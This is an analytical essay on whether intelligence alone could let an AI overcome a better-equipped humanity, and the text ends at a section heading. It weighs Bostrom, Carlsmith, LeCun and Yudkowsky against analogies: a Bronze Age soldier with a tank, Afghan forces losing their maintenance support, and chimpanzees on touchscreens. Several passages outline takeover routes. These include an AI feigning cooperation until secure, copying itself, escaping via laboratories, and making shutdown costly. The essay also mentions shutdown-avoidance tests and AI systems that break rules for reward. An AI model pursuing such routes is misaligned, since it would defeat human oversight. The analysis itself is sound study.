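# Can intelligence alone defeat a technologically superior opponent?

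## What does "intelligence alone" mean in this dispute?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most of the argument over this scenario concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One camp holds that a sufficiently intelligent agent would beat humanity even if it started out weak. The other holds that an agent without weapons, power stations and factories cannot dominate anyone, however intelligent it is. Nobody can test this directly, so both camps rely on analogies such as humans and chimpanzees, small armies that toppled empires, and a child playing a chess engine.

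These analogies are hard to judge because the two sides often mean different things by "intelligence" and "alone". The judgment also depends on what counts as winning. Domination means lasting control over an opponent, which is much more than surviving, winning a battle or driving out an invader.

### The takeover argument

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) starts from how unusual humans are. No other species has built anything like Tokyo or the Large Hadron Collider. Humans can plan, learn, communicate and cooperate in ways that other animals can't, and these abilities, combined with the culture and technology that people inherit and add to, give them the power to transform the world. Better minds than ours are possible, since neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while the clock in a modern computer can run about ten million times faster.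 If humans are in charge because of their minds, then building better minds is, in Carlsmith's words, "playing with fire".

Many writers also compare humans with chimpanzees. They argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, not stronger, so chimpanzees would have had reason to be cautious about creating humans. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never ruled them. He gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

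By "more intelligent", Carlsmith means better at planning, learning, deducing, remembering and so on, and he expressly excludes being better at achieving objectives. If he included that, the more intelligent side would tend to win by definition, and no war or animal study could count against the claim. Strength matters in the fifth of his six premises, which is that power-seeking by AI systems will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. He put the chance of all six premises being true by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

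The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a stronger claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The first proposition in Benthall's reconstruction of it, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), is that a system with a large enough edge in intelligence over its rivals will have a "decisive strategic advantage" and will determine the fate of the world. Bostrom defines that advantage as a technological lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination". So even on his account, the system has to turn its intelligence into better technology before it can win, and people disagree about whether it could do that from a weak start.

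Bostrom's route to such a lead is an "intelligence explosion", in which a system keeps improving itself. He models it as dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If the system uses its own intelligence to improve itself, O rises with I, and as long as R stays constant, I grows exponentially. Benthall instead supposes that R also rises steadily with I, because the easy improvements come first. The rate of growth then levels off towards a constant, so there is no intelligence explosion.

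He then asks how far a system could improve by itself at prediction, a central skill. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. After that it needs more hardware or better data, and how easily it gets either depends on its surroundings. This limits a mind that can only rewrite itself, but it matters much less for one that can buy processors and collect data. Benthall says that his argument is not decisive, and he grants Bostrom's first proposition provisionally, without examining it.

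### LeCun's denial and the reply

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, accepts that machines will surpass humans but denies that this determines who will be in charge. The Decoder, in *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, reports his view that people will stay on top because the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He argues that evolution gave that drive to social animals with a hierarchy, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, but not to orangutans, which are clever but not social. Politicians and business leaders often employ people smarter than themselves, most of whom don't want the boss's job, and LeCun proposes designing AI to be like them.

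He has held this position since at least 2019, when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI systems never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. In 2026, ThePrint reports, he told an interviewer that the human desire for domination does not come from intelligence.

His critics reply that an AI doesn't need such a desire if it has a goal and a human stands in the way. Carlsmith argues that a capable planner has instrumental reasons to gain and keep power, since power helps with almost any objective. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, another of the field's founders, says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

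The evidence for this is mixed. Quanta Magazine describes a test in which researchers instructed a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, let it learn that the company was about to shut it down, and told it how it could copy itself to another server. A survival instinct that appears under those conditions comes in large part from what the researchers told the chatbot. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites investigations from this year as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns reward. Critics also point out that LeCun offers no method for guaranteeing contented staff, and that many dictators began as trusted subordinates.

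Most of LeCun's argument, though, is about what an AI would want, and it could be entirely right without settling what an AI could do. His remark that the smartest humans are not the ones who dominate does bear on what an AI could do. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, collects some rough evidence for it. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. One could object that humans are too alike for this to be a fair test, but Grace points out that people can differ a great deal at a mental task such as chess. About 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, which is a large gap even compared with the one between amateur play and random moves. Still, a mind that thinks far faster than any person and can copy itself would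 differ from people far more than they differ from each other, and salaries are a poor guide to what those abilities would be worth.

LeCun's critics concede that money, connections, trust and a position in an organisation all help decide who wins. They answer that an AI could acquire these by being useful. It would do what people expect, people would hand it more decisions, and it would reveal its aims only once it was secure. They may well be right, but an AI that wins this way uses things people gave it, and it is odd to call that intelligence alone.

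### What a mind has besides intelligence

A guest who cooks dinner in a friend's kitchen draws on five different things. Her *intelligence*, in the sense of capacity, is her ability to learn, predict, plan and invent, considered apart from what she already knows or owns. It shows when the sauce splits and she works out why. Her *knowledge* is whatever she has learned or other people have taught her, including a recipe for bread that she would never have arrived at from a sack of grain. The knives and the oven are *tools*, devices that she can use directly. *Infrastructure* is what keeps the tools working and replaces them: the gas main, the repairer, the factory that makes new burners. None of this belongs to her. What she has is *access*, the ability to use tools or infrastructure that are someone else's, and it lasts until the friend shows her the door. (A burglar has access too. It need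 not come with permission.)

The friend may be less intelligent and still make the better dinner because he has cooked it a hundred times. Grace makes the same point on a larger scale with Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, a present-day American of ordinary ability. Fetching a pot of water could take Alice the whole day, while Bob can have drinks shipped to him from other continents. Bob's advantage comes from what many earlier generations left behind, which scholars call cumulative culture.

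A *technology gap* is a difference in the tools and infrastructure that two sides hold, and a *capacity gap* is a difference in what they are able to learn and invent. Alice and Bob differ in both, and the one with better technology has less capacity.

Access is the easiest item to overlook. Grace notes that what a modern person can do depends heavily on whether others employ, pay or listen to them. She guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at extracting what humanity knows, so knowledge may not be an obstacle. But people can refuse to grant AI systems legal rights, wages and positions of authority.

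### Three readings of "alone"

In an *even match*, two sides have equal resources but one has the better mind. Few people doubt that the better mind has an advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on the contest. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a brilliant player can't beat a competent one.

With *borrowed tools*, the more intelligent side has no tools of its own but can use its opponent's, by permission, persuasion or theft. Its chances then depend heavily on how much it can reach and whether the opponent notices in time to cut off its access.

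A *bare mind* can think but has no tools or access. Carlsmith observes in a footnote that in many habitats a chimpanzee would plausibly do better than a lone person without help or schooling. An AI in this position would be even worse off, since it could not pick up a stick.

People who expect an AI takeover nearly always describe the AI as using tools that humans built. Rendall and colleagues imagine a superintelligence spreading copies of itself through the internet, hacking into critical systems and persuading people not to unplug it. *We'd Lose*, the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, addresses how an AI could threaten anyone from inside a computer. When the same writers use analogies, they tend to leave out this access to tools. Rendall and colleagues compare humans controlling a superintelligence to small children controlling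 an adult, or gorillas controlling humans. But an adult is also bigger than the children and controls the money, and the humans who decide what happens to gorillas have rifles and trucks.

Those who say that intelligence without tools cannot dominate tend to picture a bare mind. Benthall's self-modifying system, cut off from new hardware and data, is close to one, and so is Alice with her pot of water. The claim is surely true of a bare mind, but hardly anyone argues otherwise. LeCun's example is different because his brilliant staff member already works in the building and has the keys, but doesn't want the job.

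The remaining disagreement is over borrowed tools. Grace asks whether Charlotte, who starts with more intelligence, will end up with a greater share of control than David, who starts with more overall control. The takeover argument works only if she will, at least when the difference in intelligence is very large, and Grace knows of no good reason to expect this. She was writing mainly about systems somewhat more capable than the best humans, and accepts that AI systems as capable together as a million human civilisations probably could take over.

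### Yudkowsky's three comparisons

Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, predicted in TIME on 29 March 2023 that humanity would suffer "a total loss" against a hostile superhuman intelligence. He offered three "valid metaphors" for the contest, each with a different kind of gap between the opponents.

In "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15", the child faces one of the strongest chess programs in existence. Both sides start with the same sixteen pieces and play by the same rules, so they differ only in skill. The example is good evidence that a large enough difference in skill can make the result certain, but it doesn't show how many pieces the engine could give up and still win. Stockfish's skill is also narrow. It cannot learn or invent anything outside chess, so the comparison is only loosely about intelligence as a capacity.

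In the comparison to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century", people on both sides have much the same brains, but the 21st century has a thousand more years of accumulated knowledge, tools and infrastructure. It would win just as surely if its soldiers were slightly less intelligent than their opponents. By itself, the comparison supports the sceptics, because the technologically superior side wins. It becomes an argument about intelligence only with the further claim that a sufficiently good mind, starting on the weaker side, could quickly produce the equivalent of those thousand years of progress.

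Yudkowsky does add this in the next paragraph. He asks the reader to picture an entire alien civilisation, thinking at millions of times human speed and at first confined to computers. It gets out by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins on demand, and builds its own technology from there. The speed counts as capacity, but the civilisation also relies on email and laboratories that belong to humans.

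Capacity itself differs only in "Australopithecus trying to fight Homo sapiens", since *Australopithecus* was a genus of much smaller-brained human relatives. This comparison is the closest to what a superintelligence would be, but it has the least evidence behind it, because *Australopithecus* died out long before *Homo sapiens* appeared and the two never fought. It also depends on which *Homo sapiens* one imagines. A platoon with rifles would add a technology gap to the capacity gap, while a lone human whom nobody ever taught anything is the case in Carlsmith's footnote.

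In Yudkowsky's own scenario, the AI begins with nothing and fights with its opponent's equipment. The cleverer side is not in that position in any of the three analogies. Two other analogies are closer. In one, a Bronze Age soldier learns to operate a modern tank that he could not have invented and cannot refuel or repair. In the other, chimpanzees learn to use tablets that humans build, charge and can take away.

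## What could a Bronze Age soldier do with a tank?

This thought experiment places a soldier from about 1300 BC beside an M1 Abrams, the US Army's main battle tank. He probably has about the same mental capacity as the people who built it, but differs from them in nearly everything else, including a vast gap in technology. Little more than a hundred generations separate him from us, in a species that is hundreds of thousands of years old, and there is no good reason to think that a Bronze Age child who grew up today would do badly at school.

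A Bronze Age soldier might have a modern crew to teach him, or he might find the tank abandoned. Either way, he has to keep it running and eventually replace it. His chances get worse at each step, and extra intelligence would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

### With a crew to teach him

GulfLINK's *M1A1 Main Battle Tank*, a US Marine Corps fact sheet, lists four crew members: a driver, a loader, a gunner and a tank commander. One man can't do all four jobs at once, so the soldier needs three other people. The driver steers from the hull. The loader lifts shells into the gun, which is hard work but easy to understand (a shell for the smaller gun on the early Abrams weighs about 40 pounds, according to the First Division Museum). The gunner aims and fires, while the commander looks for targets and decides where to go. A Hittite charioteer would find this familiar,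 because his chariot carried a driver, a fighter and a shield-bearer.

Hitting something over a mile away means allowing for the wind, the tilt of the gun and the target's movement, but the soldier wouldn't need to know how to do this, because engineers built that knowledge into the tank. It has sensors for wind and tilt, allows for the temperature of the ammunition, and calculates how far ahead of a moving target to aim.

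American recruits train for 22 weeks to join a tank crew, up from 15 before autumn 2019 (Fisher, 2020, *Longer Armor training span showing gains in skills, lethality, fitness*). Much of that time goes to skills unrelated to tanks, including first aid, hand-to-hand fighting and map reading. Recruits drive 65 simulated miles and 50 real ones, 15 of which are in and around the vehicle park. Their battalion commander says that by the end they are proficient as drivers and loaders but only "familiar" as gunners.

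Ukrainian soldiers learned to use tanks faster. When Stars and Stripes (2023) visited the American training area at Grafenwöhr in Germany, about 200 of them were in the eighth week of a 12-week crash course on the Abrams tank. Three stationary tanks fired two shots each at targets ten feet wide and about 1.2 miles away, and five of the six shots hit. The course then moved on to exercises in groups of four tanks and of about a dozen, working with artillery and reconnaissance. More than 630 Ukrainians had already finished a course on the Bradley, a lighter armoured vehicle, which The Washington Times (2023) reported took only five weeks.

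These comparisons are not quite fair, because the Ukrainians were already soldiers and had grown up with engines, screens and printed instructions. The Bronze Age soldier would first have to learn a language, what a gauge is, and why he mustn't light a fire near the fuel. We can only guess how much longer he would take, but if he needed twice as long as an American recruit, he would still finish in under a year.

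Militarnyi's *The Ukrainian military started training on Abrams tanks* reports that about half of the first 400 or so Ukrainian trainees in Germany were learning to fuel and maintain the tanks. The United States had promised Ukraine 31 of the four-seat tanks, so it was training about 13 people for each one. Crews would also be able to contact American experts after they went home. Pentagon officials had at first objected that the Abrams was too complex and expensive for Ukraine to operate, maintain and repair. The evidence from Grafenwöhr suggests that operating it was not much of a problem.

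### With nobody to teach him

Suppose instead that he finds the tank in a field with its hatches open. He has to work out that it is a vehicle, that it takes a crew of four, and which of its many switches do anything, all without being able to read the labels. He may get quite far by pressing things, but he has a limited number of attempts.

If he manages to start the engine, it burns about 10 gallons an hour at its lowest idle, according to *M1 Abrams Main Battle Tank*, a page on the private reference site GlobalSecurity.org. A full load of about 500 gallons therefore gives him about 50 hours at idle to learn everything else. Driving uses fuel much faster. Training one driver for the same 50 miles as an American recruit would take 100 gallons at the two gallons a mile that Stars and Stripes gives for the Abrams, or 350 gallons at the US Army's estimated average from the 1991 Gulf War, which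 includes time spent standing still. He also has only 40 shells, and any he fires in practice can't be used against the enemy. Some mistakes would kill him, so he couldn't learn from them.

Intelligence matters more when the soldier has no teacher. A smarter soldier would waste fewer attempts, guess what a part does from its shape and connections, and remember every result. A mind far better than ours might need very few attempts. But even that mind couldn't learn everything it needed from the tank itself. For example, it couldn't work out from the fuel gauge where fuel comes from.

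### How long one tank lasts

Suppose the soldier has a trained crew and a full load of fuel and ammunition, but no further supplies. Official figures for how far he would get vary a good deal, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what the tank is doing.

The Marine Corps fact sheet gives the M1A1, the version that fought most of the 1991 war, a cruising range of 279 to 289 miles, which implies a little under two gallons a mile in steady driving. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, interviewed crews and support staff after the war for *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), which gives the Army's estimate as about seven gallons a mile. Crews kept the engine running about 70 per cent of the time just to power the tank's electrical systems, which used fuel without covering any ground. GlobalSecurity.org gives 60 gallons an hour for cross-country driving and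 about 300 gallons for a typical eight hours. Dividing 500 gallons by each rate gives the following.

| What the tank is doing | Fuel use | How long 500 gallons lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Driving cross-country without a stop | 60 gallons an hour | about 8 hours |
| A typical mixture of driving and waiting | 300 gallons in 8 hours | about 13 hours |
| Fighting as in the Gulf, idling included | 7 gallons a mile | about 71 miles |
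| The same, if the transfer pump fails | 7 gallons a mile, with half the fuel out of reach | about 36 miles |
| Standing still at the lowest idle | 10 gallons an hour | about 50 hours |

In ordinary use, the tank runs out of fuel within a day. The US Army planned to refuel every three to five hours, partly because the pump that moves fuel from the front cells to the rear ones often broke. In one company, three of 14 tanks missed the fighting because of pump failures.

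The tank could run out of shells before it runs out of fuel. Its 40 shells would last 40 minutes at one a minute, or under seven hours at one every ten minutes. GlobalSecurity.org also lists 10,800 rounds for the two lighter machine guns and 1,000 for the commander's heavier one. If the crew fired the lighter guns at a combined hundred rounds a minute, that ammunition would last 108 minutes. Ammunition is easier to save than fuel, though, because the crew uses it only when they fire.

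A shrewd soldier would save both. He could leave the tank switched off where everyone could see it, and drive it for an hour on eight occasions when he needed to frighten people. Many people who had never seen a tank and didn't know it would run out of fuel might obey him. He could use it for longer as a threat than as a weapon, but only until people saw it stop working.

Long before that, something might break. More than 90 per cent of the Abrams tanks in the Gulf were ready to fight throughout the ground war, and crews were delighted with them as long as spare parts were available. But the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By the end, the 1st Cavalry Division had run out of about 60 per cent of the types of parts it was supposed to stock, and crews were taking parts from other vehicles. Army staff told GAO that a longer war could have been a serious problem. Sand also clogged the tanks'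 air filters. Five tanks in one company shut down in a sandstorm, and two of them stopped again within 15 minutes of their crews cleaning the filters.

A Bronze Age soldier could clean the tank's filters, since the most popular method in the Gulf was to shake them out or bang them against the side of the tank. He couldn't make a fuel pump. The turbine can burn more than one kind of fuel, so a resourceful soldier might think of using olive oil. It's doubtful that the engine would run on it for long. Even if it did, he would need almost 1,900 litres for a full load, and the same amount again the next day.

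Better tools often need more infrastructure. GAO's *Abrams Tank* found that the M1A1 cost 3.2 times as much per mile to operate and support as the M60, the tank it replaced. The soldier might do better with an older, less capable machine, and better still with a good horse.

### What happened to captured equipment

Islamic State captured some of the Iraqi army's Abrams tanks in 2014 and 2015 but never built a lasting tank force with them. This fits the calculation, but it is weak evidence because American and allied aircraft were bombing the group's vehicles at the time.

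Afghanistan is a better test because two armies used much of the same American equipment there, the government's until August 2021 and the Taliban's afterwards. The United States had given government forces more than 600,000 weapons, 300 aircraft and 80,000 vehicles, according to SIGAR, the special inspector general who oversaw US spending on rebuilding Afghanistan (*Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed*, 2023).

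Teaching Afghans to fly went reasonably well, although SIGAR recommended English lessons so that future pilots of the Black Hawk, an American helicopter, could attend the course. By the end, the air force had enough trained pilots but too few people who could repair the aircraft. In 2020, Afghan mechanics could do only about 40 per cent of the maintenance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure*. Foreign contractors did most of the work on most aircraft, and SIGAR put the American budget for this support at over $700 million in the 2020 financial year.

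The Afghan air force was short of support staff as well as mechanics. The Diplomat (2022), in an article on SIGAR's findings, points out that most members of a modern air force work in intelligence, logistics, communications, safety and budgeting, rather than as pilots or mechanics. The Americans had put much less effort into recruiting and training Afghans for these support jobs.

Stars and Stripes' *Afghan air force won't be combat effective 'within months' if advisers leave* reported an American inspector general's warning that, without contractors, no type of Afghan aircraft would stay fit for combat for more than a few months. The United States withdrew its on-site maintenance contractors in May 2021. In April and May, about 93 per cent of the AC-208s, small armed propeller planes, were ready to fly. Military.com's *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021)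 puts the June figure at 63 per cent and reports an even steeper fall for the Black Hawks. A former Afghan general later said that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks could no longer fly within months. As some aircraft dropped out, crews flew the rest harder and with less frequent maintenance, so they wore out faster.

The damage spread to soldiers who had nothing to do with aircraft. The Afghan army couldn't move its stockpiles by road quickly enough and relied on the air force, and units complained that they lacked ammunition, food and water. "We built that army to run on contractor support," a former American commander told SIGAR, in remarks quoted by VOA. SIGAR also blames the collapse on the loss of American air strikes, poor leadership, corruption, and the destruction of morale once Afghan troops understood that the Americans were leaving. But the aircraft are a fairly clear example of people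 who had learned to use a tool and then lost the infrastructure it depended on.

The Taliban's experience since then suggests that captured tools can be useful. Five years after the takeover, CBS News' *25 years after Sept. 11 attacks, Taliban rules Afghanistan again* (2026) found Taliban fighters patrolling Kabul in American armoured vehicles. The Pentagon values what they captured at about $7 billion. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Зачем «Талибану» российское оружие* (2026) repeats a Pentagon count of 40,000 vehicles, 12,000 of them Humvees. With that many, mechanics can keep some running for years with parts from broken ones.

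They have had less success with aircraft. According to the same article, the Pentagon counted 78 left behind in 2021, while *Military Balance*, a yearbook of the world's armed forces, credited the Taliban in 2025 with 28 aeroplanes and helicopters, including four Black Hawks and eight MD-530F light helicopters. The two counts don't cover quite the same machines, and sabotage explains part of the difference, because American troops disabled aircraft at Kabul airport before they left. *Οι Ταλιμπάν επανέφεραν σε πτητική κατάσταση ένα L-39 Albatros* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) describes a video from 15 November 2026 that appears to show the Taliban flying an L-39, a Czechoslovak training jet that had stood idle for about 16 years. One flight is far from an air force, but it suggests that someone in Kabul knows how to repair a jet.

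The Taliban had advantages the Bronze Age soldier lacks. They had grown up around trucks. Some of the people the Americans trained may have joined armed groups, according to SIGAR. A trained mechanic who changes sides is more useful than a manual. Above all, the Taliban live in a world with oil refineries, parts dealers and foreign governments with their own motives. Russia signed a military cooperation agreement with them on 27 May 2026 and plans to help restore their Soviet-made equipment, according to The Insider's *Moscow to help Taliban repair Soviet military equipment*. The Taliban can't make parts for a Mi-17 helicopter any more than a Bronze Age smith could, but they have access to someone who can.

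### Building the next one

Without such a friend, the soldier has to build a replacement tank himself. The armour alone combines steel with ceramic tiles, and he comes from a time when iron was still rare. He needs furnaces to make the steel and machine tools to shape it accurately, and making machine tools requires other machine tools. He also needs a turbine, optics, explosives, a computer to aim the gun, and an oil industry to supply the fuel. His crew's training is almost no help, because people learn very little about making a tank by learning to drive one.

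Two stories reverse the problem by sending a modern man into the past with his knowledge but hardly any tools. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), Hank Morgan, a foreman at an arms factory, wakes up in sixth-century England. He escapes burning at the stake because he happens to know the date of an eclipse and claims to be causing it. The frightened king makes him his chief minister. With royal protection, other people's labour and several years, Morgan builds schools, workshops, telegraph lines and railways.

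In Poul Anderson's "The Man Who Came Early" (1956), a lightning strike sends an American soldier stationed in Iceland back about a thousand years. He has studied engineering and carries a pistol. The farmer who tells the story treats him kindly and listens to him, but the soldier is clumsy at the forge, and the inventions he describes need tools that he could make only with other tools he lacks. He kills a neighbour's son with the pistol, becomes an outlaw, and dies fighting after his ammunition runs out.

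Neither story is evidence of what would really happen, since Twain could simply decide that Morgan's factories work. The comparison is still useful because Twain and Anderson agree about more than they seem to. Morgan succeeds because he gains access to a kingdom early, through a trick that needs no equipment, and has years to train people and build up from simple workshops. He also knows how to make things by hand, whereas Anderson's soldier comes from a world where engineers order their parts. Without that access and time, Morgan might have done no better than the soldier did in Iceland.

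Even so, Morgan doesn't achieve domination. The Church turns the country against him, and most of the people he trained go over to it. He and his last few dozen followers kill 25,000 knights with electric fences and Gatling guns, but the bodies shut them in and make them ill. He has overwhelming technology on the day of the battle, but he has lost the society he needed to live in and to keep his machines running.

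### What each side can take from the tank

The soldier's training gives considerable support to people who expect an AI takeover. More than three thousand years of invention separate his spear from the Abrams, but a few months of teaching might be enough for him to operate the tank competently, because he doesn't have to invent anything. An agent that starts with far worse tools can catch up very quickly if it can learn, the better tools are within reach, and someone has recorded how they work.

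They can also say that this required a certain kind of mind. In *Tool use and intelligence*, a conversation published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, one speaker objects that humans owe their advantage over lions not just to intelligence but also to weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution. Another replies that this is too simple, because a lion couldn't use the weapons. There may be a threshold of intelligence above which a creature can benefit from everything a culture has produced. The soldier is above it, so the tank and teachers that would be wasted on a lion can transform what he can do. But such a threshold doesn't show how much a creature gains by being far above it. The second speaker adds that tools increase the returns to intelligence, though not necessarily in proportion.

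Sceptics can point out that the soldier gets only eight hours of driving from the tank. Someone who can't supply or repair a tool depends on others to keep it working, and the Afghan air force found out how quickly that support can be withdrawn. This doesn't establish a limit on intelligence in general. The soldier is no cleverer than the people who built the tank, so his failure to build another is weak evidence of how a much better mind would do. Such a mind might get from simple workshops to advanced ones faster than Morgan did, but it would still have to start with the workshops it could reach and wait for physical processes such as the cooling of metal.

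A lot also depends on whom he is fighting. Against other Bronze Age armies, he has the best weapon on earth for about a day, or perhaps for years if he uses it sparingly. But the tank's makers have thousands more and know exactly when his will run out of fuel. An AI that took over human equipment would be fighting the people who made it, so it would need the fuel convoy as well as the tank. It would have to capture the convoy or give the drivers some reason to keep coming.

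The drivers may find it hard to stop. The United States could withdraw its contractors from Afghanistan without grounding any of its own aircraft. The decision would have been much harder if American squadrons had depended on the same workshops. People would face the same problem with a hostile AI if they couldn't cut off its data centres and power without shutting down systems they depend on themselves.

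## What do chimpanzees that use touchscreens show?

The Bronze Age soldier could learn to drive a tank without being able to make one, though with enough schooling someone like him might have helped design it. The gap in ability between apes that use computers and the people who make them is much larger. Apes have used keyboards and touchscreens in laboratories since at least the 1980s, and researchers have kept fairly exact records of what the apes learned and how much help they needed.

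*Operating* a device means getting it to do what one wants. *Understanding* it means knowing how it works, well enough to predict what it will do in a new situation or explain why it has stopped. *Making* it means producing another one from available materials. One animal can do all three with a simple tool. Inference's *Primate Memory* describes a chimpanzee called Fotaiu who bit the end off a plant stalk, stripped its leaves and used the remaining piece, about 50 centimetres long, to lift floating algae out of a pond. She presumably understood the stalk as well as she needed to. But an ape can operate a touchscreen for years without any idea of how it works.

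### Ayumu and the numerals

The most famous of these apes is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. His mother, Ai, was the first chimpanzee to learn to label sets of real objects with Arabic numerals. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa studied three mothers and their young, including Ai and Ayumu. Starting in 2004, when the young were four, they taught the chimpanzees to touch the numerals from 1 to 9 in ascending order, wherever these appeared on the screen. About a year later they made this a memory test. As soon as a chimpanzee touched the lowest numeral, white squares covered the rest, and it had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Guessing would rarely work, since five numerals can be ordered in 120 ways.

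To compare chimpanzees with people, the researchers showed five numerals for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before covering them. The shortest duration is too brief for anyone to look around the screen. Nine university students and Ai all did worse as the time got shorter, and Ai scored below the students' average. Ayumu did about equally well at all three durations.

Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, report that the chimpanzee Ayumu was right about 79 per cent of the time when the numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds. The students averaged about 38 per cent, but Silberberg and Kearns noted that they had not practised, while Ayumu had had many sessions. When two people practised, they matched him. Cook and Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, trained two more students, who substantially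 outperformed him.

Two people is a tiny sample, but it takes very few to refute the claim that a young chimpanzee could do something adult humans can't. The claim spread anyway. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins admits that he declared the chimpanzees the winners in a 2012 blog post, unaware that other researchers had already answered the argument for that claim.

At five and a half, the chimpanzee Ayumu could look at nine numerals, touch the first after about two-thirds of a second, and then find the other eight from memory, with an accuracy above 80 per cent. Nobody had shown a human doing this as quickly and accurately when Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) discussed the evidence in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, so Ayumu may still hold the record. Matsuzawa thinks human ancestors lost some of this ability as their brains made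 room for language. Sally Boysen of Ohio State University suggested in Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown* that people's knowledge of counting may get in their way. An animal can apparently be better than most people at a task on a human computer without being any closer to controlling it.

Researchers also disagree more broadly about how much chimpanzees can keep in mind at once. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) estimate that chimpanzees can hold one to three items and humans five to nine, and think this difference helps explain why humans build complicated technology. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a test in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.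 If the higher figures are right, a small working memory can't be the only reason chimpanzees don't build complicated technology.

### What the training took

*Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) describes how the Kyoto chimpanzees went on to two-digit numerals over three years and eight months. Each mother and her young came to the booth on 477 to 630 days in that time. A right answer earned a chime and a scrap of raisin or apple from an automatic feeder, while a mistake led to a buzzer and three seconds of blank screen. They usually did four to six sessions a day, each with 50 trials, so even the pair that came least often probably did about 95,000 trials each.

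Ayumu correctly completed the longest sequence, from 1 to 17. Six people did an easier version with four numerals at a time after hearing one sentence of instruction, and were 94 to 100 per cent accurate. Comparing that sentence with 95,000 trials would be unfair, because the people had learned numbers throughout childhood. But a researcher can tell a person what the task is, whereas a chimpanzee has to work it out from which responses earn raisins.

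When shown four consecutive numerals, the chimpanzees were right about 92 per cent of the time if all four were below 10 or all four were above it, but only 81 per cent of the time if 10 was one of the four. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa suggest that they may have ignored the first digit of numbers such as 13 and 14 and compared only the second. This shortcut works from 11 to 19 but fails for 8, 9, 10 and 11, which was the hardest run for three of the four chimpanzees tested. It can't explain all their results, because the chimpanzees also did far better than chance when one-digit and two-digit numerals were mixed, and one, Pal, reached 100 per cent with two-digit numerals. Still, it shows how an animal might get a high score without understanding the decimal system.

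### A game on two screens

Martin and colleagues sat pairs of chimpanzees at linked touchscreens, where each could touch a square on the left or the right. One player, the Matcher, won food if both chose the same side. The other, the Mismatcher, won if they chose different sides, so a player who became predictable could expect to lose.

Game theory predicts how often each player will choose each side at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy. Suppose the Matcher gets three units of food for a match on the left and one for a match on the right. If the Mismatcher goes right with probability *q*, the Matcher can expect 3(1 − *q*) units from going left and *q* from going right. These are equal when *q* is 0.75, so the Mismatcher should go right three-quarters of the time. If it went right less often, the Matcher could do better by always going left. Oddly, changing the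 Matcher's rewards should alter only the Mismatcher's behaviour. The Matcher should still choose each side half the time.

In three versions of the game, the theory predicted that Mismatchers would choose right 50, 75 and 80 per cent of the time, and the chimpanzees did so 50, 73 and 79 per cent of the time. Two groups of people, one in Japan and one at Bossou in Guinea, played only the last version. Their choices were on average about 13 percentage points away from the equilibrium prediction, compared with two for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees remained closer than the people when the researchers counted only the chimpanzees' first 400 trials, the same number that the people played.

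These results don't show that a chimpanzee would beat a person at this game, because the chimpanzees played only against each other. Playing at equilibrium only prevents a player from being exploited. Against a Matcher who chooses each side equally often, a Mismatcher who always touches the same square wins as much as one who plays the equilibrium strategy.

The comparison between species has other weaknesses, several of which the researchers acknowledge. The chimpanzees were mothers playing with their own young, and they knew touchscreens from earlier experiments. The people were strangers to each other and weren't allowed to talk, so they couldn't use language, the ability humans rely on most. Martin and colleagues doubt that such differences account for the whole result, partly because people deviate from equilibrium by similar amounts in many other experiments. They propose instead that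 the chimpanzees responded more strongly to their opponents' recent choices. Responding this way might bring play close to equilibrium even if neither player knew any game theory or knew that a computer program connected the two screens. However, the researchers' analysis of these responses leaves out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which an animal heavily favored one side.

### Looking for virtual fruit

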